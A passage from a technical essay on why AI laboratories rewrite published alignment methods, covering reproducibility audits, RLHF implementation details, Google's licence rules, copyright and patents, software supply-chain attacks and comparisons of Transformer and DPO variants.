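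The models are also much smaller than frontier models, with at most 30 billion parameters, and all have public weights. Expert routing and splitting sums across many processors may cause larger mismatches in frontier models, but their developers may also have better-matched software. The published experiments can't show which effect is larger.

Yu and colleagues also tested the trained versions of Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B outside mathematics, on three knowledge benchmarks and two programming benchmarks. Their correction had the highest overall accuracy, but its lead over the next method was within the variation between seeds. None of the studies trained a model with a published safety method on matched and mismatched engines and then compared how often the resulting models refused harmful requests, flattered users or deceived them. Without such a test, nobody can calculate how much of a safety method's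 retained effect depends on numerical agreement between engines.

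## Audits and replications of research code

Another common explanation for reimplementation is that research code is too poor to reuse. Quality can mean at least five things here, and a repository can have some of them without the others:

- The code runs on somebody else's machine.
- A new run reproduces the paper's numbers, apart from random variation.
- The code does what the paper describes.
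- Automated tests catch mistakes when someone changes the code.
- An engineer can extend the code, for instance to a new model or to more processors, without rewriting most of it.

For example, a script can rebuild a table from saved results and print the published numbers without repeating the experiment. Li's first DPO runs also finished without errors, despite the bug in the data sampler. A laboratory that wants to import a repository needs it to have all five properties and a licence. If its engineers only want a specification for their own version, the match between code and paper matters most.

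### Thirty AI studies from 2012, 2014 and 2016

Most audits measure whether code runs and reproduces the paper's results. For *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) chose the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of three years. They dropped eight that needed new data or special hardware, and spent at most 40 hours on each of the other 22.

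| Released materials | Papers | Every completed experiment agreed | Some agreed | None agreed | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Replication succeeded at least partly for six of the seven papers with code and data (86%) and five of the 15 with data alone (33%). The standard was lenient, because an experiment agreed if it led to the same conclusion, even with different numbers, and unfinished experiments didn't count against a paper. One of the full successes was based on only one experiment out of ten. The team finished every experiment in only three papers, none of which had released code.

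The samples are also tiny. If releasing code made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Researchers who release code may be more careful in general. Other attempts to rerun released code had much less success. Gundersen and colleagues cite one by Arvan, Pina and Parde, who reproduced two of eight language-processing papers.

*RECLAIM* (2026) found a similar pattern with AI agents in place of human replicators. The strongest agent reproduced 41% of papers that came with code, data and trained weights, 27% of those without weights, and 12% of those without code. The three groups contain different papers, so missing code may not explain the whole difference.

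Gundersen and colleagues were surprised that poor documentation of the code wasn't associated with failed replication, and neither were missing parts or unclear versions. But those problems can occur only in papers that released code, and nearly all of those papers were replicated successfully. The study therefore had little chance of finding a connection, and it doesn't show that documentation is unimportant.

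The study indirectly supports releasing code even if nobody will import it. The team recorded 24 cases in which a paper described its method, experiment or implementation ambiguously, and 12 of the 22 papers were ambiguous about the implementation. A reader who has the code can look up what the researchers did. However, the team ran the released code and didn't test whether reading it would have been enough to resolve the ambiguities.

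Engineers can often reimplement a method without its original code. Edward Raff tried to reimplement the algorithms in 255 machine-learning papers without using their authors' code and succeeded with 63.5%. Gundersen and colleagues think this overstates the general rate, partly because Raff worked on related methods for years and his experience helped with each new one. A frontier laboratory's engineers would have the same advantage. Gundersen and colleagues also report that Raff's success rate rose to 84% after he contacted the authors, which fits the earlier evidence that laboratories often work with the people who developed a method.

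### Audits from 2026

Research code has probably improved since 2016, because large conferences now ask authors about code and data. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most careful recent checks. It covers 1,463 measurements from the main results tables of 36 papers that the machine-learning conference ICML selected as Spotlights in 2026. Five people tried to reproduce each measurement on separate servers, with help from coding agents.

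The code ran for about 83% of the measurements. It gave compatible numbers for 70.3% of all measurements and incompatible ones for 12.5%. Missing files, software dependencies or faults in the code blocked 12.7%, and the remaining 4.4% needed restricted access or too much computing power.

These figures describe only papers with usable code. Of 742 Spotlight papers, only 241 had code and weren't purely theoretical. Wang and colleagues drew 50 of those at random and then excluded 14, six of them because code or other materials were unavailable. *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) puts the share of major-conference papers that release code at around 50%, but cites another count of only 20%.

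The definition of a match also matters, because it makes unstable methods easier to "reproduce". A published score counted as compatible if it lay within about three standard deviations of the mean of the five new runs, or within 1% of that mean if this allowed a wider margin. If the new runs average 80, the margin is 0.8 points with a standard deviation of 0.2, but about 6 points with a standard deviation of 2. For 22.4% of all measurements, the published score was compatible but the new runs differed from one another by more than a tenth of that score. Only 47.9% were both compatible and stable.

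Much of the information missing from the repositories was practical, such as which package versions to install and which command produces which number. When Wang and colleagues had an agent repair the code and write down these steps, the average success rate of four AI models rose from 76.4% to 92.6%. They tested only measurements that people had already reproduced, so the rise shows how much preparation helps when a result is sound.

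A run can fail even when the code is sound. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) reports an audit of 133 tables and figures from 36 papers at the STAI-X conference. The papers' authors first declared what their code should reproduce and what might prevent it, and an AI agent then did the checks. Of the 133 checks, 85 were unsuccessful, but 68 of those required no follow-up from the authors. For example, authors may have had to withhold private data or may have provided only a short demonstration of a long experiment. Three of the 48 successful checks still called for clarification or repair.

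Audits of research code can also contain errors. Dong and colleagues report that the organizers of a large reproduction effort for ICML 2026 withdrew a claim that one paper was wrong, because the reproduction had compared running times in different units. According to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), volunteers pointed coding agents at papers and published their logs, and an automated judge checked the results. According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, at least one claim was verified in 51% of 2,226 papers, 266 papers (12%) were fully reproduced, and independent teams reached conflicting results on 242. Given these conflicts, the low rate of full reproduction can't be blamed on the papers alone.

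The most worrying faults for reuse are those that produce no error message. For *ReproRepo*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected 7,553 problems that users reported on GitHub while trying to reproduce 1,149 papers. Depending on the conference, between 52% and 59% were classed as "silent wrong setup", which can mean a configuration that differs from the paper's. The sample contains only repositories with at least one complaint, so it can't show how common such faults are. But an engineer who imported one of these repositories could train a large model with the wrong settings and find out only from the results, if at all.

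None of these audits was designed to cover alignment code in particular.

### Rebuilding seven vision models for Google

The audits concern people who want to reproduce a paper's reported results. Jiang and colleagues instead studied engineers who build on published computer vision models. They analysed 348 defects from 27 popular open-source projects and interviewed 12 people. Six of the 12 had led student projects at Purdue University, where a team rebuilt seven published models over two years.

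Google paid for the student team's work, and its engineers supervised the team in weekly meetings. The team wrote 7,643 lines of code at a cost of about $15,000 per model, more than half of which went to computing. According to Jiang and colleagues, Google uses the seven models in its products. This is a case of a large AI developer paying for new versions of published models to fit its own software, although the models aren't alignment methods and students did most of the work.

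At least three interviewees mentioned each of the four main challenges:

- **Model operationalization** means working out which code and settings produced the published model. One leader found that the researchers had used a faster algorithm than the one in their paper, which mentioned the faster version but didn't explain it.
- **Performance debugging** means finding out why a rebuilt model runs but is less accurate or slower than the original.
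- **Portability of operations** is difficult because functions with the same name can behave differently in two frameworks, or may not exist on some hardware. The team had to redesign parts of one model for Google's TPU chips because the original used arrays whose sizes changed during the run.
- **Customized data pipelines** are hard to test, partly because they often process images at random. One practitioner estimated that dealing with bad data took about 30% of a project's time.

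Only the first of these is mainly a complaint about research code. Portability problems come from differences between software stacks, so they would occur even if the original code had no faults.

Most defects in setting up the environment, preparing data and building the model caused a crash, which helps the engineer find the fault. In training, 72% of defects did not cause a crash, and the most common symptom was lower accuracy than expected, which is why performance is so hard to debug. Jiang and colleagues mostly chose the issues with the most comments, so these percentages may overstate the share of difficult problems.

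The original code was useful even to a team that was replacing it. The Purdue engineers loaded the published weights into their own version of a model and compared the two programs' outputs layer by layer. They also gave both versions of a loss function the same random numbers and checked that the results agreed up to rounding. A paper alone can't supply such tests. They require at least part of the original code to run, so code read as a specification is more valuable if it also works.

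### Rebuilding OpenAI's summarization RLHF

The closest equivalent for an alignment method is *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, in which Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt a 2020 OpenAI project that used RLHF to train models to summarize Reddit posts. Earlier comparisons of reinforcement learning code had shown that small details can determine whether PPO trains stably, so the team listed 25 implementation details.

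Huang and colleagues reimplemented OpenAI's summarization pipeline for open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They kept the original three stages. Supervised fine-tuning uses 116,722 posts with human-written summaries, a reward model then learns from 92,858 comparisons between summaries, and PPO trains the language model to score well on the reward model. They used OpenAI's released code as the specification and consulted it often, down to the line that settled a particular question.

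In one case, Huang and colleagues found that the code disagreed with OpenAI's paper. The reward model's final layer starts with random weights, and the paper gives their distribution as $\mathcal{N}(0, 1/(d+1))$, where $d$ is the length of the model's activation vectors. The code uses $1/\sqrt{d+1}$ instead. They call the paper's formula a typo, but the two may describe the same distribution in different notation, since statisticians usually write the variance second, while programming libraries usually take the standard deviation, which is its square root. An engineer who took the paper's number for a standard deviation would start with weights about 45 times too small when $d$ is 2,048.

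Three other details show how a small choice can spoil the training.

**Padding and end tokens.** The software leaves the padding after each summary out of the loss. Many programmers use the end-of-text token as padding as a shortcut, so the software leaves out the real end token too. If a 30-token summary is followed by one end token and 22 padding tokens, the model trains only on the first 30 and doesn't learn where to stop. According to Huang and colleagues, such models often keep writing. The same shortcut would also disturb the reward, because their code finds the end token by looking one place before the first padding token. In one of their examples, the score is 0.65 at the end token and 0.24 at the question mark before it, so the code would read 0.24.

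**Dropout.** PPO, like GRPO, compares each token's current probability with its old one. Before the first update, the ratio should be exactly 1 because the weights haven't changed. With dropout on, random noise could give a token probabilities of 0.30 and 0.40 in two passes with the same weights, a ratio of 1.33. In this setup, PPO ignores any further push towards a token once its ratio exceeds 1.2, so the noise would make it discard a useful signal. Dropout also makes the penalty for moving away from the original model unreliable. Huang and colleagues therefore turned it off in all three stages. This problem resembles the training-inference mismatch, but it can occur within a single program.

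The reward model learns only from its score at the end token, so its score for an unfinished summary is meaningless. Huang and colleagues let the model write exactly 53 tokens, cut the text at the first end token, and give a fixed score of −1 if there isn't one. They suspect that OpenAI did the same. The penalty discourages unfinished summaries only if finished ones usually score above −1. The code helps with this by shifting all scores so that human-written summaries average zero. If an engineer copied the −1 but not the shift, finished summaries could score around −3, and the model would then get a higher score by never stopping.

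These explanations are convincing, but Huang and colleagues didn't measure how much each detail contributes. They report training both with and without only one optional step, reward whitening, which rescales the rewards in each batch to a standard deviation of 1. With whitening, the judge preferred the model's summaries less often, and the summaries were shorter. Among summaries of similar length, the two versions did about equally well. Whitening therefore lowered the overall win rate mainly by shortening the summaries, and a laboratory that looked only at that rate might mistake the loss for a drop in quality. Huang and colleagues also found that padding on the left instead of the right changed the largest reward model's average score by only about 0.0005.

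As in OpenAI's work, larger models generally did better at every stage. GPT-3.5, used as the judge, chose the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries over the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The two larger models also outperformed a 1.3-billion-parameter model released by OpenAI. A retained effect can't be calculated from these results because the base models and learning rates differ from OpenAI's, and the judge didn't exist when OpenAI published its work.

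The smallest model was much less reliable. Huang and colleagues trained each size with four seeds, and two of the 1-billion-parameter runs went wrong. Both earned a higher reward than the others, but the judge preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. Some of these summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces. The reward model at this size was a poor measure of summary quality, agreeing with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, against 73% and 77% for the larger ones. An engineer who tested the pipeline only once, on the smallest model, could easily have mistaken this failure for a bug in the code.

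### Incentives and plain code

The usual explanation for the gaps in research code is that researchers are rewarded for publishing results, so they gain little from writing tests or updating dependencies once a paper is out. Gundersen and colleagues cite a related argument by Varoquaux and Cheplygina, that researchers will optimize for publication as long as nothing rewards clarity. Little direct evidence supports this explanation, but the STAI-X audit is consistent with it. The conference refused to publish papers with unresolved code problems, and authors responded to the 20 issues it raised with revised code, extra materials or explanations. Reviewers eventually closed all 20, although full reproduction remained unverified in some cases. The audit had no comparison group, so it can't show how many authors would have responded without the threat of rejection.

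However, better incentives might not produce code that laboratories import. Tests and room for extension help people who build on a repository, but they also add files, options and layers of abstraction. Someone who only wants to know what a method does may be better off with a short, plain script. One of the Purdue leaders described "digging through their code and figuring out what is being used and what isn't". Readers don't have this problem with the DPO loss, which is seven statements long.

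If a plain script's settings have undocumented differences from those in the paper, every team that copies the settings inherits the differences, although they are easier to spot in a short script. For a laboratory that plans to write its own version, the most useful release might be a short script with a few saved inputs and outputs. Engineers could check their version against these, as the Purdue team did, and the release would take far less work than a maintained library.

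## Licence and security rules on outside code

Even when research code works, a company's lawyers or security staff may not let engineers run it. Google's open-source documentation is the fullest published account of such rules at a frontier developer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek don't appear to have published anything comparable, so outsiders can't tell how typical Google is.

Licensing can't explain every rewrite, even at Google. *Using*, an introductory page of Google's documentation, says that employees can use most open-source software in their work.

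### Google's rules for outside code

Google keeps outside code, data and compiled programs in a separate directory of its main repository, called third_party. The rule covers even a snippet from Stack Overflow or a library that an employee once wrote for a PhD thesis. It also applies to experiments, so a researcher can't put an outside DPO script in the experiments directory for a quick trial. Outside code that Google has modified or ported stays in third_party too, so a researcher who wants a published method among the company's own files has to reimplement it.

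Google sorts licences by what they demand. The main groups are:

| Group | Examples | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Apache 2.0, MIT, BSD | Google includes the copyright notice when it distributes the software |
| Reciprocal | Mozilla Public License | On distribution, Google also publishes the source code of the library and of its own changes to it |
| Restricted | GPL, LGPL | On distribution, Google may have to publish its own connected code as well |
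| By exception only | Purchased software, Creative Commons licences that forbid adaptations | Each program that uses the package needs an exception |
| Barred | AGPL, non-commercial licences | Google doesn't allow the code |

The conditions in the first three rows apply once Google distributes software to others. Training software normally stays inside the company, which suggests that even GPL code could be acceptable for that purpose. If a licence isn't on any of Google's lists, engineers need approval for each use, and approval for one project doesn't cover another.

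Google's *The One Version Rule* also allows only one version of a package in third_party, whatever its licence, and a modified copy under another name counts as a second version. A team's program might use the DPO code, which needs an old version of a library, and a colleague's tool, which has just moved to the new version. The program would then depend on both versions, and untangling them can take days or weeks. Google always approves exceptions of less than a month. Longer ones need a director's signature, and permanent ones are rare.

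This rule suits alignment research poorly because researchers often make a variant by copying a repository and editing it, as they seem to have done with *dr dpo*. If Google's reviewers treated that repository as a modified copy of the DPO code, a team that wanted to compare the two methods couldn't keep both in third_party for long. A team that wrote its own DPO code could add the variant as an option.

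Every package also needs an owner. Google's *//third_party Owners' and Users' Responsibilities* requires owners to watch for vulnerabilities, patch them and use versions that the original developers still support. They must help with upgrades that other teams need, even if their own team gains nothing. An owner who wants to stop must find a successor or delete the package. Teams that don't want these duties "should avoid using open source code at Google".

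The rule on supported versions may be the hardest for a paper's repository to meet. Google accepts unmaintained code only by special exception, and researchers often stop updating a repository soon after publication. A small reimplementation also needs maintenance, but the lab's engineers decide when to change it.

### One repository under four licences

Suppose a Google engineer wants to import the DPO repository, and suppose it came with each of four licensing conditions in turn.

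If the code is under Apache 2.0, the engineer can use it. Under Google's procedure for repositories outside its main one, the engineer separates any bundled packages, saves an unmodified copy of the code with its licence and a description file, and asks for a licence review. Reviewers generally respond within one or two business days. Code that handles outside content or carries other security risks also goes to the security team, usually without delaying the launch. After that, the engineer can modify the code freely. Getting permission may take little longer than writing the DPO loss from scratch, so the lasting burden is the owner's duties.

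If the code is under the AGPL, the engineer can't use it at all. This licence can require a company to publish the source code of a service that people use over a network, even if the company never distributes the software. Google's *AGPL Policy* explains that its main products are such services and that much of its code is closely connected, so one careless import could affect much of it. The ban still covers a DPO training script, even though the script doesn't serve users and might never trigger the duty to publish. Employees need permission even to install an AGPL program on a work laptop. The engineer could check whether Google has the same code under another licence, which it sometimes does.

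Non-commercial licence terms also prevent reuse. Google regards everything it does as commercial, including research, so its researchers can't use such code even when the licence was meant to help researchers.

A Google engineer can read unlicensed code on GitHub but can't import it, because Google requires all outside code to have a licence. Even when code is public, copyright reserves copying to the authors unless they give permission. The simplest solution is to ask them to add a licence. Academics who want people to use their method have good reason to agree.

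In the last three cases, the engineer can still implement DPO from the paper. Nobody seems to have counted the licences on alignment repositories, so it's unclear whether these cases are common enough to explain much of the rewriting.

### Copyright, patents and data terms

Copyright protects the code a programmer writes, but not the idea behind it. US law excludes procedures, processes and methods of operation, and EU law excludes the ideas and principles behind a program. Rafailov and colleagues therefore can't use copyright to stop anyone from computing the DPO loss. They could object if someone broke their repository's licence by copying the code or by translating it line by line into JAX, since a close translation usually counts as a derivative work.

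The seven-statement loss function is a borderline case for copyright. There are only a few sensible ways to write a short formula in PyTorch, and US courts give little or no protection to code that the idea more or less dictates. The data loading and training loop leave far more room for choice, so copying them is riskier.

Reading code as a specification doesn't infringe copyright by itself, but an engineer who has just studied a file may unintentionally reproduce its structure. The traditional safeguard is a clean room, in which one team reads the original and writes a description, and a second team that has never seen the code writes the program from that description. If a lab used a clean room for the summarization method that Huang and colleagues rebuilt, the first team would have to include details such as the shift in the reward scores, or the second team's program might train badly.

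A patent can cover the method itself, so a laboratory can infringe it even if it writes all its own code. Google, for instance, obtained a US patent on dropout in 2016. Rewriting can even increase the patent risk, because the Apache licence grants permission to use the contributors' patents only with the software they released, not with a version written from the paper. Patent clauses can also be a reason to reject a licence. Google bars a licence from the software company Sybase because the licence ends if Google brings any patent case against Sybase or a contributor, even over unrelated software.

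Reimplementing a method doesn't change the licence on its data. If a preference dataset has a non-commercial licence, Google can't train on it, whether it uses the original code or its own.

Contracts may also restrict the use of a model's output. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid customers from using output to develop competing models. The preference data for Zephyr, whose recipe NVIDIA repeated, came from GPT-4's ratings of other models' answers. A competitor that asked GPT-4 for new ratings to train its own model could break those terms, no matter how it obtained the DPO code. It is less clear whether a competitor would break them by only downloading ratings that somebody else collected, because a contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it.

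### The chardet dispute

AI coding tools have made rewriting code easier and raised a new legal question. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) describes a dispute over a Python library that detects which character set a text uses. Mark Pilgrim wrote chardet and released version 1.0 in 2006. It had always been under the LGPL, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep the same licence. In March 2026 Dan Blanchard, its longtime maintainer, released version 7.0.0 under the much looser MIT licence, against Pilgrim's wishes.

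Blanchard had practical reasons for rewriting chardet. According to Meeker's *The Chardet Controversy*, the LGPL blocked an attempt to add chardet to Python's standard library in 2015. Blanchard also wanted to fix performance problems. In a statement that Willison reproduces, Blanchard says he started in an empty repository without access to the old code and told Claude not to base anything on LGPL or GPL code. He concludes that version 7.0.0 is an independent work.

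Blanchard's rewrite of chardet was not a traditional clean room, because he knew the old code well and Claude may have seen it in training, since it had been public for two decades. Starting from an empty repository removes neither problem. But critics would still need to find protected material in the new version. Willison (2026) quotes Richard Fontana, a co-author of version 3 of the LGPL, who saw no basis so far for requiring the new release to use the LGPL, though he said he wasn't giving legal advice.

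A laboratory that asked a coding agent to rewrite an AGPL repository would face the same uncertainty. Its legal position would be stronger if the agent worked only from the paper, although the agent's training data might still include the repository.

### Security risks from dependencies and checkpoints

A Python package runs with the permissions of the person or job that starts it. On a training cluster, those permissions may allow it to read the model's weights, use passwords for storage systems and start other jobs, so a malicious package could do far more harm there than on a student's laptop.

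Checkpoints can carry the same risk. PyTorch's traditional format uses pickle, a Python file format that can contain instructions as well as numbers, so opening someone else's file can run their code. PyTorch now uses a restricted loading mode by default, and a newer format called safetensors is designed to hold weights without executable code. Using an old research script that needs unrestricted loading reintroduces the risk.

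Wang and colleagues found that research repositories often leave out package versions. Without them, the installer fetches a recent release each time, so the code that runs may differ from the code somebody reviewed the day before. In abandoned repositories, nobody repairs old vulnerabilities or notices when an attacker takes over a maintainer's account.

### Supply-chain attacks in 2026

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the victims already trust. On 24 March 2026, attackers added password-stealing code to LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to many companies' AI models. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, counts more than 119,000 downloads of the affected versions. The first user report arrived after 1 hour and 19 minutes, and PyPI blocked the package 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload.

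PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations did not pin a version. LiteLLM usually gets about 1,700 installations a minute, which would be about 258,000 in that window, and 119,000 is 46% of that.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, report a much shorter exposure of about 40 minutes. Their account and PyPI's are both first-hand, but PyPI's longer window fits the download count better, because at the usual rate there would be only about 68,000 installations of all versions in 40 minutes.

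Attackers got into LiteLLM again on 21 October 2026, despite the security work that followed the first attack. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the company had accidentally published a key in May and removed the file but never cancelled the key, which the attackers used to reach its repositories. According to LiteLLM, its own release system built, signed and published the malicious version, so the package would probably have passed a check that it came from the usual source. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads.

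In April 2026 the developers of PyTorch Lightning, a framework for training neural networks, found malicious code in two releases. In their advisory, listed in the vulnerability database OSV as *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), they told users to replace all passwords and keys the code might have reached and to rebuild affected systems.

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes how malicious code in TanStack, a common open-source library, reached two employees' devices in May as part of a wider attack. The attackers took a limited amount of login material from internal code repositories. OpenAI found no evidence that they had accessed user data or compromised production systems or intellectual property. After an earlier incident involving another package, OpenAI had begun introducing a minimum age for new packages and checks on their origin, but the two devices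 didn't yet have the new settings.

In these cases the attackers chose widely used packages, which give access to many victims at once, and none of the attacks went through a paper's repository. They are therefore good evidence that dependencies are dangerous, but only weak evidence that research code is more dangerous than other code. A laboratory that rewrites DPO still imports PyTorch and its dependencies, so it remains exposed to this kind of attack.

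Avoiding a package sometimes helps. In May, attackers tampered with the AI company Mistral's Python package. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that LiteLLM was safe because it sent requests directly to Mistral's service and never imported the package. Its developers had in effect written the small part they needed, as a laboratory might do with the DPO loss. They still relied on a general library for web requests. Attackers also compromised LiteLLM itself in October.

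### Cheaper protections than a rewrite

PyPI recommends lock files, which record the exact version of each package and a checksum, a short code computed from its contents. If someone changes the package, the checksum no longer matches and the installer rejects it. PyPI also recommends waiting a set period, such as three days, before installing new releases. PyPI took about two and a half hours to block LiteLLM's malicious releases in March, and the October version stayed up for about two hours, so a three-day wait would have avoided both. Waiting also delays urgent fixes, so PyPI advises users to scan for vulnerabilities and install security fixes early.

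A laboratory could copy one version of a research repository, review it, pin its dependencies and run it in an environment without access to valuable weights or the internet. This is often less work than a rewrite, especially for a short trial. It gives weaker protection once the method moves into the main training run, because the code then needs access to the weights.

Published security standards for AI laboratories concentrate on that last problem. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by how capable an attacker each should stop, and recommends keeping the weights on a small number of tightly controlled systems. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, it described limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. At an illustrative limit of 10 megabits per second, a thief would need about 31 hours to copy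 the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, which take up 140 GB in BF16. A stolen password would take a fraction of a second, so the limit does much less to protect the login credentials that attackers sought in the incidents above.

The more tightly a laboratory controls the systems around its weights, the more checks each new dependency is likely to need. For a seven-statement function, those checks could easily take longer than rewriting it. This is an inference, since no laboratory has published how long its engineers spend on either task, and neither RAND nor Anthropic tells laboratories to rewrite outside methods.

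### Lost reviews and fixes

A private rewrite also has security drawbacks, because fewer people examine the code and the laboratory no longer receives outside fixes automatically. Users sent PyPI 13 reports about LiteLLM in March. Outsiders also found the averaging error in Hugging Face's library. If a laboratory had made the same error in private code, only its own staff could have found it.

This objection is strongest for large libraries such as PyTorch and vLLM. It is much weaker for a paper's repository that is no longer updated, because a laboratory loses very little outside review by rewriting it. Keeping a modified copy of an active project can be the option that takes the most work. Google warns that a heavily modified copy needs frequent manual work to merge in changes from new versions.

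Laboratories that reimplement a method can still get some of the benefit of outside bug fixes by following the original project's bug reports and checking their own code for the same faults. This takes little time for DPO, but a laboratory's full reinforcement learning stack may soon differ so much from the original that the project's fixes no longer apply.

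## Controlled comparisons of reimplemented methods

A laboratory can write correct code for a method, clear it with its lawyers and match its numerics, and still find that the method does little for its own models. Researchers can measure this by reimplementing many published methods in a single codebase and training a model with each one under the same conditions. Two careful studies of this kind tested language model architectures, so they are only indirect evidence about alignment methods, but they show how much the number of successful methods depends on how researchers count them.

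### Transformer variants at Google

The Transformer is the neural network design behind nearly all current language models. Researchers have proposed many changes to it, but few have caught on. Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt dozens of these changes in Google's T5 codebase to find out why, and reported the results in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They pretrained a standard model with 223 million parameters and each variant on web text, then fine-tuned them on language understanding, summarization and question answering. They also trained each variant from scratch to translate English into German. Almost all variants used the same optimizer and learning rate, and most matched the standard model in either parameter count or computation.

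Most of the changes brought no meaningful gain, and 15 of the 51 variants reached a lower final pretraining loss than the standard model. The changes that clearly helped were mostly of three kinds. Some were small, such as a new activation function, and some added parameters or slowed the model down. Others had been developed in the same codebase, including mixtures of experts and some versions of an attention method called Synthesizer.

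The successes from the same codebase are weak evidence that a method can depend on details of the software its inventors wrote it in, which would matter a great deal for reimplementation. The two mixture-of-experts designs also had about three and five times as many parameters as the standard model. And people who develop a method in one codebase usually test it on that codebase's models and data, so the study can't separate the effect of the software from the effects of the models and data.

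A reimplementation can also preserve a method's quality but make it slower. Product key memory, which looks up stored values as the model reads, lowered the loss from 1.838 to 1.798, but training ran at 0.25 steps per second instead of 3.5. Narang and colleagues attributed its very high operation count to an inefficient implementation in Google's software. An engineer who tried only this version could reasonably reject a method that might run well in other software.

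To check their code, the researchers wrote to the creators of 12 techniques. The six who replied all confirmed that the new versions were correct. This makes coding errors an unlikely explanation for the overall result, although many of the variants had no outside review.

They also tested whether poor settings explained the weak results, using the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly. After 65,536 steps its loss was 2.40, compared with 2.182 for the standard model. Only two of the 25 configurations they tried improved on 2.40, and the better one reached 2.265. Tuning therefore closed 62% of the gap, but the loss was still higher than the standard model's. The two better configurations reduced the number of repetitions from 16 to 2 and made the model slightly larger, which removed much of what made the method distinctive.

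### Newer changes at Tencent

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison at Tencent in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They tested 19 changes, most of which the Google study hadn't covered. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on about 23 billion tokens and averaged their accuracy over 12 standard tests. Their baseline, a Llama-style model, already included RMS normalization and the SwiGLU activation function, two small changes that had helped in the Google study and have since become standard. The newer changes therefore had to improve on a stronger design.

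Three baseline runs with different seeds averaged 48.29%, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points. Zhao and colleagues counted a change as a nominal improvement if it scored more than two standard deviations (about 0.42 points) above that average. Six changes met this threshold, six scored at least that far below the average, and the other seven fell in between.

With 19 comparisons, chance alone will often produce a difference of this size. If the comparisons are independent and each has a 5% risk of a false positive, the risk of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. To account for this, the Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, so a change needs a p-value below 0.0026. Two changes met this threshold. Softpick, which sets below-average attention weights to zero, gained 0.9 points, and HybridNorm, which moves some of the normalization steps, gained 0.7.

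They then trained some of the models again with 3 billion parameters. HybridNorm failed with all three seeds, breaking down between steps 2,800 and 3,500 each time. Softpick trained normally and gained about 0.95 points. That leaves one success out of 19, but other reasonable criteria give other counts:

| Criterion | Successes out of 19 |
|---|---|
| More than two standard deviations above the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters | 6 |
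| Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5% | 5 |
| Bonferroni correction | 2 |
| Bonferroni correction, plus stable training and a gain at 3 billion parameters | 1 |

No result remains significant under a stricter reading. The p-values behind the table treat the baseline's standard deviation as known, although it was estimated from only three runs. For Softpick, Zhao and colleagues also ran three seeds of the method itself and used Welch's t-test, which allows for the small samples. The p-value was 0.0053, which is convincing for a single planned comparison but is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0026.

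The results for larger models suggest the opposite. All seven promising changes or combinations that finished training at 3 billion parameters beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The best, a combination of two known changes, had been within the noise at the smaller size. All seven comparisons share a single baseline run, so if that run was unusually poor, every gain is inflated. But even the smallest gain is more than four times the standard deviation measured at 1.2 billion parameters, so a laboratory that planned to train 3-billion-parameter models could reasonably count all seven as successes.

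The count also depends on the shared training recipe. Each method kept its own settings from the original paper, but all used the same learning rate, schedule and data. Zhao and colleagues accept that a different recipe might have stabilized the models that failed at 3 billion parameters.

One of the methods that failed, HyperConnections, gives the model several parallel channels between layers. The published version also mixes those channels at each layer's input, but the shared codebase couldn't do that, so the team built only part of the method. Their version scored 2.0 points below the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters and broke down at 3 billion. A laboratory whose training stack has similar limits would get a similar result and could easily blame the method.

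Some failures were hard to see in the loss. Sigmoid attention, which scores each earlier token separately instead of making the scores add up to 1, raised the validation loss by only 2.4% but lowered average accuracy by 16 points.

### DPO variants in a shared codebase

For alignment algorithms, the closest equivalent is Li's study of about 240 training runs. He compared eight algorithms on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, though not every algorithm at every size. He also tested DPO and 19 variants at 1.5 billion parameters, with five runs each. In his framework, a new algorithm supplies only its loss function, and everything else stays the same. The training data came from the models' attempts at school mathematics problems, and the main test was GSM8K.

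None of the 19 variants beat DPO by a statistically significant margin. DPO averaged 49.8%. The best variant, ORPO, reached 53.9%, but its p-value of 0.013 was above the corrected threshold of 0.0026. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 38.2%, more than 11 points lower. In *SimPO* (2024), which introduced that method, Meng, Xia and Chen had also found that many DPO variants had no advantage over the original.

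The variants may still be useful even though none produced a significant gain. With only five runs per method and a strict threshold, the test would probably have missed a variant that improved DPO by two or three points. Li states that five runs give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gain, but this is hard to believe when ORPO's gain of 4.1 points failed the test.

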